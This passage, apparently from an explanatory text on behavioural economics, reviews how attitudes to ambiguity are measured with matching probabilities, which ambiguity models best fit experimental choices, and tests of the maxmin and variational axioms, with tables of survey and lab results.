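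The maxmin chooser with p between 1/6 and 1/2 corresponds to α = 0.75. If she holds equal amounts of the two assets, gaining a unit in one state counts a third as much as losing a unit in the other, so she will keep the amounts equal unless one asset costs more than three times as much as the other. At α = 0.6, she will keep them equal until the price ratio passes 1.5.

If φ and the utility function are smooth, there is no kink, so the person holds equal amounts only when the prices are equal. She shifts gradually towards the cheaper asset as the prices diverge, and ambiguity aversion makes this shift more gradual, much as risk aversion does. A kinked model therefore better describes someone who keeps exactly equal holdings over a wide range of prices, unless she is following a rule of thumb.

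Because of the kink, maxmin also halves the value of the bet on black compared with the bet on red, however small the prize. In the smooth model, the discount for ambiguity becomes negligible for small prizes if the person also has a guaranteed payoff. For the chooser with the square-root φ and a bonus worth 1, ambiguity lowers the value of the bet by 1.6 per cent when the prize is worth 1, but by only 0.2 per cent when it is worth 0.1.

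### Assumptions about known probabilities

Source theory is the only model in the second table that does not, in its standard version, assume expected utility for known probabilities. The smooth model assumes it directly, and the others do so because they use the Anscombe and Aumann framework. These models therefore rule out the common ratio and common consequence effects, even though people often show these effects in problems similar to the classic ones. Choquet expected utility does not have to make this assumption, because Gilboa derived a version in 1987 that uses Savage's acts and does not need lotteries with known probabilities.

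The weighting function for known probabilities in the stock-index example produces a common ratio effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, it gives the options almost the same values as the prospect theory function does.

Dean and Ortoleva (2012), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, instead extended maxmin to cover both kinds of violation: aversion to ambiguity, and attraction to certainty when the probabilities are known. Their axiom captures both by applying the idea of hedging to lotteries with known probabilities as well as to ambiguous acts.

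Assuming expected utility for known probabilities can also distort conclusions about ambiguity. Suppose someone treats known and unknown probabilities alike but overweights small ones, so that she values any 5 per cent chance of a prize at 0.169 times the prize's utility. An observer might compare her bet on an event she considers 5 per cent likely with sure amounts of money, and assume that she would value a known 5 per cent chance at 0.05 times the prize's utility. The observer would then wrongly conclude that she seeks ambiguity. Comparing the bet directly with known chances of the same prize would avoid this mistake.

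## How are attitudes to ambiguity measured with real money?

Researchers usually measure attitudes to ambiguity by comparing an uncertain bet with known chances of the same prize. They look for the bet's matching probability, which is the known probability of winning that a person finds just as good as the bet.

### Finding a matching probability

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, measured matching probabilities in a survey of the Dutch population. Participants saw two boxes, each containing 100 balls that could be purple or yellow, and won €15 if a purple ball came out of the box they chose. They knew that box K held 50 balls of each colour, but they did not know the proportions in box U. The procedure had three steps:

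1. The person chose box K or box U, or said that they were equally good.
2. If she chose K, the next question offered a worse version of K, with only 25 purple balls. If she chose U, it offered a better version, with 75.
3. The questions continued to narrow the range until she found the boxes equally good. After six rounds without a tie, the researchers took the midpoint of the remaining range.

Researchers can also show all the known probabilities in one list and ask people to mark where they would switch.

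Someone whose matching probability is 40 per cent gives up 10 percentage points of her chance of winning to avoid the unknown box. This assumes she considers purple and yellow equally likely in box U. Participants could change the winning colour, but only about 1 per cent did, so few seem to have favoured a colour or suspected a trick.

Utility drops out of the measurement because both options offer the same prize. Let W(E) be the weight a person gives to winning if event E happens, and w(q) the weight she gives to a known probability q. At the matching probability m,

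W(E)·u(€15) = w(m)·u(€15), and so W(E) = w(m).

A dislike of risk that comes from the utility function therefore has no effect on m. If she distorts known and unknown probabilities in the same way, the distortions cancel too, and m is her subjective probability. The participant whose weighting functions illustrated source theory valued a bet on a 5 per cent stock movement at 0.261 times the prize's utility. This person values a known 19 per cent chance of the prize equally, so the matching probability is 19 per cent, whereas expected utility for known probabilities would imply 26 per cent.

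The cancellation requires that the weight on an event not depend on the prize. This condition holds in maxmin, α-maxmin, Choquet expected utility and source theory, but can fail in the variational and smooth models. In the earlier variational example, doubling the prize's utility lowers the matching probability of the bet on black from 0.208 to 0.111.

### Likely gains, unlikely gains and losses

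Dimmock and colleagues varied the likelihood of winning by adding boxes with balls of ten colours. In one question, people won if a particular colour came up, which has a 10 per cent chance by symmetry. In another, they won if any of the other nine did. *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015) used the same method with 2,991 Americans and a $15 prize, and added a question about an imaginary $15 loss. In both surveys, participants could win money on one randomly selected choice about gains. The table shows the percentage who chose the known box (averse) or the unknown box (seeking) in the first round of each question. The rest were indifferent.

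| Question | US averse | US seeking | Dutch averse | Dutch seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a gain | 18.5 | 60.0 | 33.5 | 49.4 |
| 50% chance of a gain | 52.4 | 37.7 | 68.3 | 22.1 |
| 90% chance of a gain | 57.7 | 29.5 | 53.2 | 35.3 |
| 50% chance of a loss | 33.6 | 39.6 | not asked | not asked |

Most people avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely, but more people seek it than avoid it when a gain is unlikely. Symmetry implies chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent for the three gains, but the average matching probabilities were 24, 48 and 71 per cent in the US and 22, 40 and 69 per cent in the Netherlands. These much narrower ranges are evidence of insensitivity.

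These averages exaggerate how insensitive a typical person is. The Dutch medians were 10, 39 and 89 per cent, so the middle participant was almost neutral to ambiguity for both the unlikely and the likely gain. Careless answers could raise the average for the unlikely gain, because they can be much further above 10 per cent than below it. But carelessness alone would not make people choose the unknown box more often than the known one, as they did in both countries.

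The evidence on losses is weaker. American respondents' matching probability for the loss averaged 48.6 per cent, slightly below neutral, and no money was at stake. Dimmock and colleagues did not use real losses because people may take more risks with money they have just received, and taking participants' own money raises ethical problems. They cite earlier experiments in which real and imaginary losses gave similar results.

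*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) describes a fourfold pattern in the wider literature. People tend to avoid ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and to seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses. The US survey cannot confirm the whole pattern, because its only question about losses used a 50 per cent chance.

In questions about gains, the half of the Dutch sample who answered for imaginary money appeared less averse to ambiguity than the half who answered for real money. Almost all of the difference came from people with little education, who rarely take part in university experiments.

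Individual answers were noisy even with payment. The American researchers added two questions to check each person's matching probability for the 50 per cent gain, and 42 per cent of participants contradicted an earlier choice at least once.

People may treat very rare events differently from other events. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, found that people gave very unlikely events more weight on their own than as part of a larger event. Someone who does this might pay more for separate bets on several unlikely events than for one bet that covers them all, and so could lose money in a series of trades. About a third of participants were close to neutral.

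### Events whose probabilities nobody knows

Symmetry provides a neutral benchmark for coloured balls, but not for share prices or the weather. Suppose someone would rather bet that the price of copper will rise tomorrow than bet on a coin toss. She may like ambiguity, or she may think a rise is more likely than not.

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to make these unknown beliefs cancel out. Their experiment, described in a 2016 draft, used the Amsterdam stock index and a €20 prize. In one part, they divided the possibilities into three events: the index falls by more than 0.2 per cent, stays within 0.2 per cent of its starting level, or rises by more than 0.2 per cent. They then measured six matching probabilities, one for each event and one for each pair of events. Let m₁ be the average for the three single events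 and m₂ the average for the three pairs. The two indices are

aversion: b = 1 − m₂ − m₁

insensitivity: a = 1 − 3(m₂ − m₁)

A person who is neutral towards ambiguity has matching probabilities equal to her beliefs. Her beliefs in the three events add up to 1, so their average, m₁, is 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the pairs, so her beliefs in the pairs add up to 2 and their average, m₂, is 2/3. Both indices are then zero, whatever she believes about the stock market. A person with a positive b gives up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguity. If a person has a positive a, her matching probabilities rise too little when a second event is added to the bet, and if a = 1, they do not rise at all on average.

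The following numbers are invented. Anna expects the index to stay about the same, while Ben expects it to fall. All figures are percentages.

| Event | Anna's belief | Anna's matching probability | Ben's belief | Ben's matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 20 | 22 | 60 | 50 |
| Stays | 50 | 43 | 30 | 29 |
| Rises | 30 | 29 | 10 | 15 |
| Falls or stays | 70 | 57 | 90 | 71 |
| Falls or rises | 50 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
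| Stays or rises | 80 | 64 | 40 | 36 |

A researcher would see only the matching probabilities. For both people, the single events average 0.313 and the pairs average 0.547, so

b = 1 − 0.547 − 0.313 = 0.14

a = 1 − 3 × (0.547 − 0.313) ≈ 0.30

Anna and Ben have the same attitude to ambiguity and differ only in their beliefs. If the researcher had looked only at bets on a fall and assumed each event had a one-third chance, Ben's 50 per cent would have looked like ambiguity seeking.

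The two sets of scores match exactly because these matching probabilities follow a straight line (8 percentage points plus 0.7 times the belief). If they followed a curve, beliefs would affect the scores somewhat, but a neutral person would still score zero on both.

For coloured balls, researchers can calculate equivalent indices by fitting a straight line to the matching probabilities. The Dutch averages were 0.12 for aversion and 0.41 for insensitivity. The American estimates imply similar insensitivity (0.40) but less aversion (about 0.05).

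Insensitivity may mean that people consider a wide range of probabilities. In the α-maxmin model that Dimmock and colleagues fitted to the American data, the average person considers probabilities from 6 to 46 per cent for the event with a 10 per cent chance. The range extends much further above 10 per cent than below, so even someone with a slight aversion to ambiguity (α = 0.56) will prefer the unknown box.

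The stock-index experiment supports the view that insensitivity also reflects cognitive ability. Time pressure made participants more insensitive but not more averse to ambiguity, even though it did not change how uncertain the stock market was.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended the method beyond three events. The aversion index does not depend on people's beliefs if every possible outcome makes exactly half of the bets win. Researchers can therefore measure aversion with one bet on an event and another on its opposite, but they need at least three events to measure insensitivity.

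### Differences between sources of uncertainty

In *Source Theory*, Baillon and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Tversky and Fox in which basketball fans avoided ambiguity about urns but sought it when betting on basketball games.

Gutierrez and Kemel (2025), in *Measuring natural source dependence*, explain how to distinguish a preference for one source of uncertainty from a difference in beliefs. An investor who would rather bet on a rise in a domestic share than in a foreign one may think the domestic share is more likely to rise. But if she would also rather bet on a fall in the domestic share than in the foreign one, beliefs alone cannot explain both choices.

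To compare sources more precisely, researchers can find events that a person considers equally likely. They first split all the possibilities into two events that she is equally willing to bet on, which implies a subjective probability of one half for each. Splitting each event again in the same way gives quarters, and so on. They can then find, for instance, which probability in the foreign market she is as willing to bet on as a one-half probability in the domestic market.

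Gutierrez and Kemel applied their approach to three datasets, each with a local and a foreign source of uncertainty. On average, people preferred the familiar source, but a substantial proportion preferred the unfamiliar one. People also differed in how sensitive they were to changes in likelihood within each source.

This method also avoids a problem with comparing matching probabilities between people. Two people may each give up 10 percentage points of their chance of winning to avoid ambiguity, but those points are not worth the same to both if they weight known probabilities differently.

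### When random payment removes the ambiguity

When experimenters pay for only one randomly selected question, people who dislike ambiguity have a way to avoid it without revealing their dislike.

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) tested whether people behave as if they use this opportunity. Participants knew that bag K held one red and one blue chip, but they did not know the colours of the two chips in bag U. In the red question, they chose between €10 if a red chip came out of K and €10.20 if a red chip came out of U. The blue question was the same for blue chips. Choosing K means giving up 20 cents of the prize to avoid ambiguity, which the researchers call strict ambiguity aversion.

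Suppose a person chooses U in both questions and a die determines which question counts. She then has an even chance of winning, whatever is in bag U, so the ambiguity disappears, as it does when a coin decides between the bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Choosing K twice also gives her an even chance, but of a smaller prize. If she considers the two questions together, she should therefore choose U twice, however much she dislikes ambiguity, but she will choose K twice if she considers each question separately.

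One group picked a colour and answered only that question, so they had no second answer to combine with it. The other groups answered both questions, and the random selection came either before or after the other steps.

| Group | Order of events | People | Strictly averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Choice, chips drawn | 84 | 50% |
| Before | Paid question drawn and sealed, choices, chips drawn | 87 | 28.7% |
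| After | Choices, chips drawn, paid question drawn | 87 | 25.3% |

Two more groups answered six questions each, with similar results. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices into one problem and the rest treated each choice separately.

Of the 174 people in the Before and After groups, 72 chose U twice and only 15 chose U for red and K for blue. Random choice would have made all four combinations of answers equally common, although it would also have produced rates of 50 and 25 per cent, since one group had to choose K once and the others twice.

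The estimate of one half is still rough, because occasional mistakes make people less likely to choose K twice than once. In the red question, 47 per cent of the Before group and 53 per cent of the After group chose K, about the same as in the Single group. The shares were lower only in the blue question, at 39 and 32 per cent.

The most reliable remedy is to ask each person only one question and pay them based on their answer. However, one answer is not enough to determine a matching probability, and the stock-index method needs six. Researchers could give different people different known probabilities and estimate how attitudes are distributed in a group, but they would not learn any one person's attitude precisely.

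Another proposal is to select the paid question before people choose and seal it in an envelope. A person might then reason that the envelope already contains either the red or the blue question, so only one of her choices matters and the other cannot protect her. The Before group used this procedure, but its rate of strict aversion did not differ significantly from the After group's.

Some theories suggest that the experimenter should also fill the unknown bag only after selecting the paid question. In a follow-up with 215 people, strict aversion was still 11 percentage points lower in the groups with random payment than in the groups that answered one question. The pandemic cut the study short and the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level, so the study does not settle whether filling the bag later helps.

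The same problem could affect the stock-index method. Exactly three of the six bets win whatever the index does, so someone who always takes the uncertain bet has an even chance of winning if the experimenter pays for one question at random. The balance that cancels out beliefs can therefore cancel out ambiguity too, and the measured aversion may be too low. Random payment is less likely to explain ambiguity seeking, because in the groups with six questions about the bags, most people who were not strictly averse were weakly averse or neutral, and few sought ambiguity.

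## Which ambiguity model predicts people's choices best?

A matching probability shows how much a person gives up to avoid ambiguity, but several models can usually explain the same matching probability. To tell the models apart, researchers give people many varied choices, fit the models to their answers, and check which model fits best or best predicts further answers. No model has consistently performed best. The smooth model, α-maxmin and a form of prospect theory have each come first in at least one comparison, and a substantial minority of people behave much like expected-utility maximisers.

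### Bets on a bingo blower

A fair comparison needs an ambiguous event that participants trust. Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008), in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, point out that people may avoid an unknown urn because they suspect the experimenter has rigged it to save money. They used a bingo blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps table-tennis balls of three colours moving. People can see the balls but can't count them unless there are only a few, so they have some idea of the proportions without knowing the exact probabilities.

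Participants answered 162 questions, each a choice between two bets on the colour of the next ball drawn. Depending on the colour, a bet lost £10, won £10 or won £100. One randomly selected question determined the payment. The researchers fitted twelve theories to part of each person's answers and used them to predict the rest.

In the final results, from 2010, the best predictors overall were maxmin, α-maxmin and maxmax expected utility. Maxmax expected utility values an act by its highest expected utility over the set of priors. The researchers suggested that people simplify a difficult problem instead of applying a sophisticated rule. Older rules that ignore probabilities, such as choosing the bet whose worst payoff is highest, did badly. Hey and Pace (2014), in *The explanatory and predictive power of non two-stage-probability theories of decision making*, summarised the same study more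 cautiously, writing that modern models such as Choquet expected utility did only marginally better than subjective expected utility.

Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014) reanalysed these choices in *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity*, adding a version of prospect theory based on source theory. This model predicted the choices better than subjective expected utility, Choquet expected utility, maxmin, maxmax and α-maxmin.

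Hey and colleagues had also tested cumulative prospect theory, but in a form that gave each event its own freely estimated weight, as Choquet expected utility does. With three colours, this form requires six weights per person. The source version needs only two subjective probabilities, since the third follows from them, plus the few parameters of a weighting function. A model with fewer parameters is less likely to fit a person's errors as if they were preferences, which helps it predict new choices.

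Hey and Pace used the bingo blower again with 129 people, but asked them to divide money instead of choosing between bets. In each of 76 problems, participants split tokens between two colours, or between one colour and the other two combined. Each problem had its own exchange rates between tokens and money. For 66 people the blower held 2 pink, 3 yellow and 5 blue balls, so these people could probably count the pink and yellow ones. For the other 63 it held four times as many of each, which made the ambiguity greater. The average payment was £24.60.

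They compared five models: subjective expected utility, Choquet expected utility, α-maxmin and two newer ones.

- Vector expected utility starts from ordinary expected utility and adjusts it for how much the outcomes vary. In the version that Hey and Pace fitted, an ambiguity-averse person moves a fixed amount of probability from the best outcome to the worst.
- The contraction model averages the lowest expected utility over a set of priors with the expected utility at the centre of the set.

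Hey and Pace concluded that some recent models improve little on older ones, and that the more sophisticated models are the most disappointing. Choquet expected utility, for example, fit people's choices only slightly better than subjective expected utility. Researchers usually compare models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the choices people actually made. The average per person was −157.29 for subjective expected utility and −154.68 for Choquet, a gain of 2.6. But Choquet has four more parameters, all event weights, and a common rule, the Akaike criterion, requires a gain of at least one for each, or four in total. By that rule, the extra weights were not worth including for the average participant.

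These results depend on the forms that Hey and Pace chose for the models. In α-maxmin, for instance, they defined the set of priors by a minimum probability for each colour. They acknowledge that another kind of set could produce different results, and they don't claim to have tested the models in general.

### Lotteries with stated second-order probabilities

These comparisons did not include the smooth model, which requires people to have a probability for each possible prior. Hey and colleagues left it out because the bingo blower does not present the uncertainty in two stages. Conte and Hey designed an experiment to suit the smooth model in *Assessing Multiple Prior Models of Behaviour under Ambiguity*.

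Their 149 participants chose between two-stage lotteries. Each lottery had several sets of red and blue balls, all visible on a screen. If a lottery counted for payment, the experimenter would pick one of its sets at random, with equal chances, and then draw one ball from it. The participant won €40 if the ball was her chosen colour. After each choice, the computer removed a random set from one of the two lotteries and asked her to choose again, until that lottery had one set left. This gave 256 choices per person. Because every bet paid either €40 or nothing, the researchers did not need to estimate a utility function.

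One study fitted four models to each person's choices and compared them using statistical tests that penalise extra parameters. The smooth model fitted best for 56 per cent of participants, expected utility for 24 per cent, rank-dependent utility for 11 per cent and α-maxmin for 9 per cent.

This design put α-maxmin at a disadvantage because the model considers only the best and worst sets in a lottery. Suppose that lottery X has three sets of ten balls, containing 2, 5 and 8 winning balls, and that lottery Y has sets with 2, 7 and 8. Y is clearly better, with an average chance of winning of 57 per cent compared with 50 per cent for X. Yet under α-maxmin with α = 0.6, both lotteries are worth 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.44. α-maxmin also predicts that removing a middle set never changes a lottery's value, although participants repeatedly saw middle sets removed. Conte and Hey were not surprised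 by the model's poor performance, because it ignores information that participants had.

The task was arguably not ambiguous, since participants could have worked out the overall probability of winning each lottery. Expected utility assumes that they do so. Conte and Hey concluded that more than half of their participants did not reduce two-stage lotteries to one stage in this way. Like some others, they doubt that stated second-order probabilities describe ambiguity well.

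An earlier experiment by Halevy (2007) included both kinds of uncertainty. Participants priced bets on four boxes of ten chips. The first box held five red and five black chips, and the second held an unknown mixture. In the third, a random draw made every number of red chips from 0 to 10 equally likely. The fourth was equally likely to hold all red or all black chips. Anyone who works out the overall probabilities should price the first, third and fourth boxes equally. According to Hey and Pace, Halevy concluded that no single model captured everyone's preferences.

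### Dividing a budget among three assets

All these comparisons assume a particular form for the models, for people's errors, or for both. A model could therefore do badly because of the assumed form and not the theory. Dembo and colleagues avoided most of these assumptions by checking how close each person's choices came to being consistent with whole families of models, whatever the person's utility function.

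Dembo and colleagues used the three-asset experiment by Ahn and co-authors (2014), in which one state had a known probability of one third and the other two shared the rest in an unknown proportion. Each unit of an asset paid one token if its state occurred. The 154 participants each made 50 choices, each time by picking a point on a three-dimensional graph. The computer varied the prices randomly between rounds, and one randomly selected round counted for payment. Random payment can let people hedge against ambiguity, but Dembo and colleagues argue that hedging would be difficult here because participants made 50 different choices in sequence without knowing the next prices.

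Ahn and co-authors fitted models with an assumed utility function to each person's choices. They could not reject subjective expected utility for a majority of participants. Most of the others showed statistically significant attitudes to ambiguity or gave extra weight to good or bad outcomes. But failing to reject a model does not show that it fits well, and inconsistent choices can distort the estimated parameters.

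#### The efficiency score

An efficiency score measures how close a person's choices come to being consistent. In a simplified example with two assets, a person has a budget of 100 in each round. In one round, the first asset costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, and she buys 20 units of the first and 40 of the second. In another round, the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 units of the first and 20 of the second. Each time, she could have bought the other combination for only 80, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first combination, and her second implies the opposite.

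If both budgets had been just under 80, she could not have afforded the other combination in either round, and the contradiction would disappear, so her efficiency score is 0.8. In general, the score is the largest fraction to which all the budgets can shrink before the choices stop contradicting the model. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and a score of 0.9 means that the person wasted up to 10 per cent of her budget through inconsistent choices.

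#### Four nested tests

Dembo and colleagues calculated this score under four increasingly strict requirements:

1. **Basic consistency.** Some utility function over the three payoffs, increasing in each of them, explains the choices.
2. **The multiple-prior class.** The function also treats the two unknown states alike and respects the known probabilities. For example, the person must prefer 30 tokens in both unknown states and 10 in the known state to the reverse, because the first option gives a two-thirds chance of the higher amount.
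3. **A single prior.** The function treats all three states alike, as it should if the person gives each a probability of one third. Economists call this probabilistic sophistication. It allows people to distort probabilities, as long as they do so in the same way for known and unknown states.
4. **Subjective expected utility.** The value of a portfolio is the average of the utilities of its three payoffs.

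Each requirement includes the ones before it, so a person's score can only stay the same or fall from one test to the next. The size of each fall measures the effect of the added requirement.

Someone who makes the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment can pass the second test but fail the third. Suppose the two unknown assets cost 2 and 4 and the known one costs 3. With a budget of 170, she buys 20 units of the cheaper unknown asset, 30 of the known one and 10 of the more expensive unknown one. When the prices of the unknown assets swap, she swaps her holdings of them too. In both cases she holds more of the known asset than of either unknown one, even though one of the unknown assets is cheaper.

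A person who thinks all three states are equally likely should not do this. She could have bought 30 units of the cheapest asset and 20 of the known one for 160, with the same chance of each payoff. Her score on the third test is therefore 160/170, or 0.94. Her score on the second test is 1, because both choices are consistent with maxmin.

In this experiment, maxmin, α-maxmin and several other models share a kinked formula, which Dembo and colleagues also tested. They tried many values of α for each person and left the utility function free. The kinked model belongs to the multiple-prior class and includes subjective expected utility as the case α = ½. Neither the kinked model nor the single-prior model is a special case of the other, so either can fit a given person better.

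#### Results

Only 20 of the 154 people were perfectly consistent, and nobody was perfectly consistent with subjective expected utility. Most came close to basic consistency, with a median score of about 0.96. The table gives the percentage of people who scored above each of three thresholds.

| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
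| Kinked model | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Single prior | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Better of the kinked and single-prior models | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Whole multiple-prior class | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

The single-prior model fitted 69 people better, the kinked model fitted 66 better, and the remaining 19 were tied. The single-prior model described more people very well, although the kinked model described more people moderately well. Many departures from expected utility in an ambiguous task may therefore have little to do with ambiguity, since a person who weights probabilities the same way whether or not she knows them would fit the single-prior model.

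Using the better of the two models for each person raised the score by an average of 0.038 over subjective expected utility. The score improved by more than 0.05 for 44 people and did not improve for 15.

Individual participants fit the models differently. One almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two unknown assets and a different amount of the known one. Her choices were close to basic consistency, with a score of 0.943, but scored only 0.660 under subjective expected utility. The kinked model raised this to 0.852. Another participant spent about the same amount on each asset in every round, as someone with logarithmic utility would, and scored 0.991 under subjective expected utility. A third bought close but unequal amounts of the unknown assets. The kinked model explained about half of the possible improvement, and a different multiple-prior model, perhaps the smooth one, might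 explain the rest.

Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model directly because they found no practical way to do so without restricting its utility function, its attitude to ambiguity or its weights on the priors. But if those weights treat the two unknown states alike, the smooth model also belongs to the multiple-prior class, so nobody's score under that version can exceed their score for the whole class.

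#### How strong is the aversion to ambiguity?

The best-fitting α was usually just above ½, the value for subjective expected utility. Most people's estimates lay between 0.45 and 0.6, and nearly all were below 0.65, which suggests mild ambiguity aversion on average. When several values of α fitted a person's choices equally well, the researchers chose the one closest to ½, so the estimates may slightly understate how strongly some people react to ambiguity.

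The average score was only about 0.62 to 0.65 when α was close to 0 or 1. That counts against the extreme version of maxmin, in which a person considers every possible division of the unknown two thirds. It does not rule out maxmin with a narrower set of priors, because these choices cannot separate α from the size of the set. Even an α of 0.65, near the top of the estimates, is equivalent to maxmin with each unknown probability between 0.23 and 0.43.

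#### Does the extra flexibility explain the better fit?

A more general model can never score lower than a special case of it, so part of the improvement over subjective expected utility is automatic. Taking the better of two models for each person adds to this advantage, and the efficiency score does not penalize flexibility. Dembo and colleagues also did not use one set of choices to predict another, so their results show how well the models can describe people's choices but not how well they would predict new ones.

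They checked whether the multiple-prior class fit better than the single-prior model only because it is more flexible. They simulated people whose choices were random but fit the single-prior model as well as the real participants' choices did. Allowing multiple priors improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, so the real departures from a single prior were not just random error. A different single prior would not have improved the fit much, since equal probabilities for all three states gave close to the best average fit.

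Ambiguity also mattered more for some people than for others. For 80 of the 154 people, the score dropped more from the multiple-prior class to subjective expected utility than from perfect consistency to the multiple-prior class. For the other 74 it dropped less, so most of their departure from expected utility came from inconsistencies that no model in the class can explain. When Dembo and colleagues repeatedly recalculated the scores from random halves of each person's choices, the difference between the two drops was statistically significant for all but 14 people.

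### Why the winners differ

In their American survey, Dimmock and colleagues found that α-maxmin explained choices about gains best among the multiple-prior models they considered. Maxmin could not have fit best, because it cannot explain why most respondents sought ambiguity when a gain was unlikely. People have less reason to seek ambiguity in a bingo blower experiment or a budget task with fairly likely events.

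| Analysis | Task | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis of the bingo blower bets | 162 choices between bets | Prediction | Maxmin, maxmax and α-maxmin best overall |
| Kothiyal and colleagues | The same bets | Prediction | Source-based prospect theory best |
| Hey and Pace | 76 divisions of tokens between colours | Fit and prediction | Little gain from the more sophisticated models |
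| Conte and Hey | 256 choices between two-stage lotteries | Fit and prediction | Smooth model best for about half of people |
| Dimmock and colleagues | Matching probabilities in a survey | Fit | α-maxmin best for gains |
| Dembo and colleagues | 50 divisions of a budget among three assets | Fit, with any utility function | Near tie between the kinked and single-prior models |

No analysis in the table included every leading model. The smooth model ranked first only in a task that stated second-order probabilities, which α-maxmin does not use. Prospect theory ranked first on the bingo blower bets only after Kothiyal and colleagues added a version with fewer parameters. The ranking might have changed again if they had also included the smooth model, with some assumption about people's second-order probabilities.

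Models can rank differently on prediction than on fit, because a flexible model may fit one set of answers closely by treating mistakes as preferences. But predictive scores can depend heavily on rare mistakes. In the first analysis of the bingo blower bets, a single answer accounted for 398 of the 401 log-likelihood points that maxmin lost on one participant's predicted choices. The researchers left that participant out of the averages. Conte and Hey describe a more extreme case, in which a person follows expected utility perfectly in the choices used for fitting but makes one mistake in those used for prediction. Because the fitted model has an error rate of zero, it gives that mistake a probability of zero, which is enough to reject the right model.

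To reduce this problem, Conte and Hey also estimated a mixture model, which pools everyone's choices. It assumes that a share of the population follows each theory and that the parameters vary smoothly among its followers. They fitted the model to 25 of the 49 tasks and used it to classify people by their choices in the other 24.

| Method | Smooth | Expected utility | Rank-dependent | α-maxmin |
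|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person fitted separately | 56% | 24% | 11% | 9% |
| Mixture model, estimated shares | 49% | 26% | 20% | 5% |
| Mixture model, classified by prediction | 53% | 22% | 22% | 3% |

The smooth model comes first under every method, but the share for rank-dependent utility roughly doubles when the choices are pooled. Individual labels are less stable than these totals. The mixture model gave almost 90 per cent of people a probability of at least 0.9 of belonging to one type, yet 27 per cent of participants changed type depending on which half of the tasks the researchers used to classify them. Conte and Hey think that some of these people have no fixed way of valuing the lotteries. A confident classification from over a hundred choices therefore may not predict which model will describe the same person's next hundred choices.

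### The missing variational model

None of these comparisons included variational preferences as a separate model. Hey and Pace mention it, but it is not one of the five models they fitted. It is harder to fit than most other models because a researcher would have to assume a shape for the whole penalty function, such as a quadratic curve. A poor fit could then be due to the assumed shape rather than the theory.

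The portfolio data nevertheless limit how well some versions of the model could do. A version belongs to the multiple-prior class if its penalty treats the two unknown states alike and accepts only priors that give the known state a probability of one third, and if the person always gives each state some weight. At most 68.2 per cent of people could score above 0.9 under such a version.

The limit for multiplier preferences depends on what counts as a state, as it did for Ellsberg's urn. With the three payoff states, treated as equally likely, the model can do no better than subjective expected utility, with 28.6 per cent of people above 0.9. The higher limit applies if the states are instead the possible divisions of the unknown two thirds.

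## Do people obey the axioms behind maxmin and variational preferences?

Researchers can test the axioms of variational preferences without guessing the shape of the penalty function. If people violate one of these axioms, no penalty function can make the model fit their choices. Likewise, if they violate one of the axioms of maxmin, no set of priors can make that model fit.

### Adding and scaling known chances

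Suppose an urn contains ten red balls and ten others that are yellow or green, and a maxmin chooser thinks that between three and seven are yellow. A bet on yellow then wins with a probability between 0.15 and 0.35, so its matching probability is the minimum, 0.15. If red also wins, the range becomes 0.65 to 0.85 and the matching probability becomes 0.65. Adding red, which has a known probability of 0.5, therefore raises the matching probability by exactly 0.5.

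Baillon and Placido used this prediction to test several models at once. An extra known chance adds the same utility in every state, like a guaranteed bonus, so the prediction follows from α-maxmin, Choquet expected utility and variational preferences. Economists call the property constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

Maxmin also predicts constant relative ambiguity aversion. Removing the red balls doubles every possible chance of drawing yellow, so the range becomes 0.30 to 0.70 and the predicted matching probability doubles to 0.30.

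The experiment, run in Rotterdam, used an urn that held ten yellow and green balls, with at least one of each, and the experimenters added different numbers of red, black and blue balls. Participants chose between bets on the urn and known chances of the same €30 prize. Of the 78 people recruited, eight repeatedly chose options that were clearly worse, which left 70 for the analysis.

When Baillon and Placido added a known chance of a quarter or a half, matching probabilities rose by 2 to 4 percentage points more than constant absolute aversion predicts. People therefore became less averse to ambiguity as their overall chances improved. When they scaled the chances down, matching probabilities fell more than proportionally.

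The next table classifies each person by both tests, allowing an average error of 5 per cent. "Falling" means aversion falls as the person becomes better off.

| | Relative aversion rising | Relative aversion constant | Relative aversion falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute aversion rising | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Absolute aversion constant | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Absolute aversion falling | 0 | 6 | 25 |

Absolute aversion was constant for 29 of the 70 people and fell for 31. Maxmin requires people to pass both tests. Only 18 did, and many of them were neutral to ambiguity, which makes both tests easy to pass. Of the 29 people classified as ambiguity-averse, four passed both. Noisy answers probably moved some people out of the constant categories, so these counts may understate how many obey the axioms.

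Variational preferences allow departures from proportional scaling, but only in one direction. For any λ between 0 and 1,

min [λ·Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s)) + c(P)] ≥ λ·min [Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s)) + c(P)],

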